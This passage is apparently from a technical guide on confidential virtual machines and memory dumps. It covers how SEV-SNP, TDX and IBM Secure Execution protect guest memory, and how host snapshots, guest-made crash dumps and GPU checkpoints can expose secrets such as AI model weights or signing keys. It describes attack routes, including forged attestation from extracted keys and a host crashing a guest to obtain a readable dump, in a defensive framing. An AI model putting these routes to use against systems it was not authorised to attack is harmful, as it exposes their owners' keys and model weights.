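Researchers have broken these protections in several ways, including watching how ciphertext changes, exploiting firmware bugs and attaching cheap devices between the processor and its memory. Manufacturers can fix some of the bugs with updates but generally don't promise to stop attacks by someone who can tamper with the hardware. These attacks don't by themselves make an ordinary host snapshot readable, and a stolen snapshot stays encrypted unless the attacker also got the key while that machine was running. False attestation is a greater danger for model weights. Some hardware attacks have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look confidential. If an AI company then sent its model there, the attacker could dump the machine's memory in plaintext. Confidential computing therefore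 works better against a curious administrator or a thief with access to the host's storage than against an operator who tampers with the servers.

### Dumps made inside the guest

A confidential virtual machine's memory appears as plaintext to software running inside it, including the guest kernel and the tools that make core dumps, heap dumps, process checkpoints and kernel crash dumps. If one of these tools writes its file to an unencrypted virtual disk or sends it over an unencrypted connection, the host can read the file.

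| Image | What it contains | Who can read the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Host's dump or snapshot, with debugging off | Shared pages; private pages encrypted, blank or missing | Nobody, except any secrets in shared pages |
| Host's dump, with debugging on | Private pages in plaintext, if the host asks for them | The host's administrators |
| Confidential live migration | Pages encrypted for the destination's trusted software | The guest, after it arrives |
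| Core dump, heap dump or kernel crash dump made in the guest | Plaintext | Anyone who can read the destination |
| GPU core dump or checkpoint made in the guest | Plaintext weights, if the settings include them | Anyone who can read the destination |

Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the guest keeps running, and a dishonest host may be able to crash it deliberately, for example by feeding it faulty data from a virtual device. If the guest then saves a kernel crash dump where the host can read it, the host gets the secrets without breaking any encryption.

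The owner therefore has to disable dumps inside the guest or protect them there. Xu's method is especially useful in this case because the guest can write the dump to its own encrypted disk without anyone at the untrusted console, and the extra copy of the volume key is in private memory, which a host snapshot doesn't reveal.

This limit also applies to the confidential virtual machines that Microsoft chose for its consumer signing service. If the host dumps the memory of one of these machines, the dump should not contain a readable signing key. But the dump that Microsoft described in 2023, and never found, was of a crashed signing process. If a similar process crashed today with a key in its memory, a dump made inside the guest could still contain the key, and only Microsoft's other controls would stop that dump from leaving production.

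### IBM's dumps for the guest's owner

IBM Secure Execution, which protects virtual machines on IBM's mainframes, lets the host make a dump that only the guest's owner can decrypt. A part of the firmware called the ultravisor controls access to the guest's memory and encrypts any page before the host can read it. On machines that support such dumps, the process is:

1. When building the guest's image, the owner permits dumps and includes a secret key. The tool encrypts this key so that only the ultravisor on approved machines can read it.
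2. If the guest fails, the host's administrator requests a memory dump with the usual commands.
3. The ultravisor gives the host encrypted copies of the guest's memory and processor registers, with the extra data needed to decrypt them later.
4. The host saves these in a file and sends it to the owner.
5. The owner decrypts the file with the secret key and opens it in a debugger.

This resembles public-key dump encryption, except that the guest doesn't have to make the dump itself. It works even if the guest's kernel is too damaged to run kdump, and the guest's disk never holds a plaintext file. The owner can also forbid dumps when building the image.

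SEV-SNP and TDX have no direct equivalent in common use. Their debug settings let the host read the guest's memory, which the owner wants to prevent. IBM's system doesn't help with most large AI models, because they run on NVIDIA GPUs, which IBM's mainframes don't support. An AI company that wants a full dump from a confidential GPU server has to make the dump inside the guest and encrypt it there.
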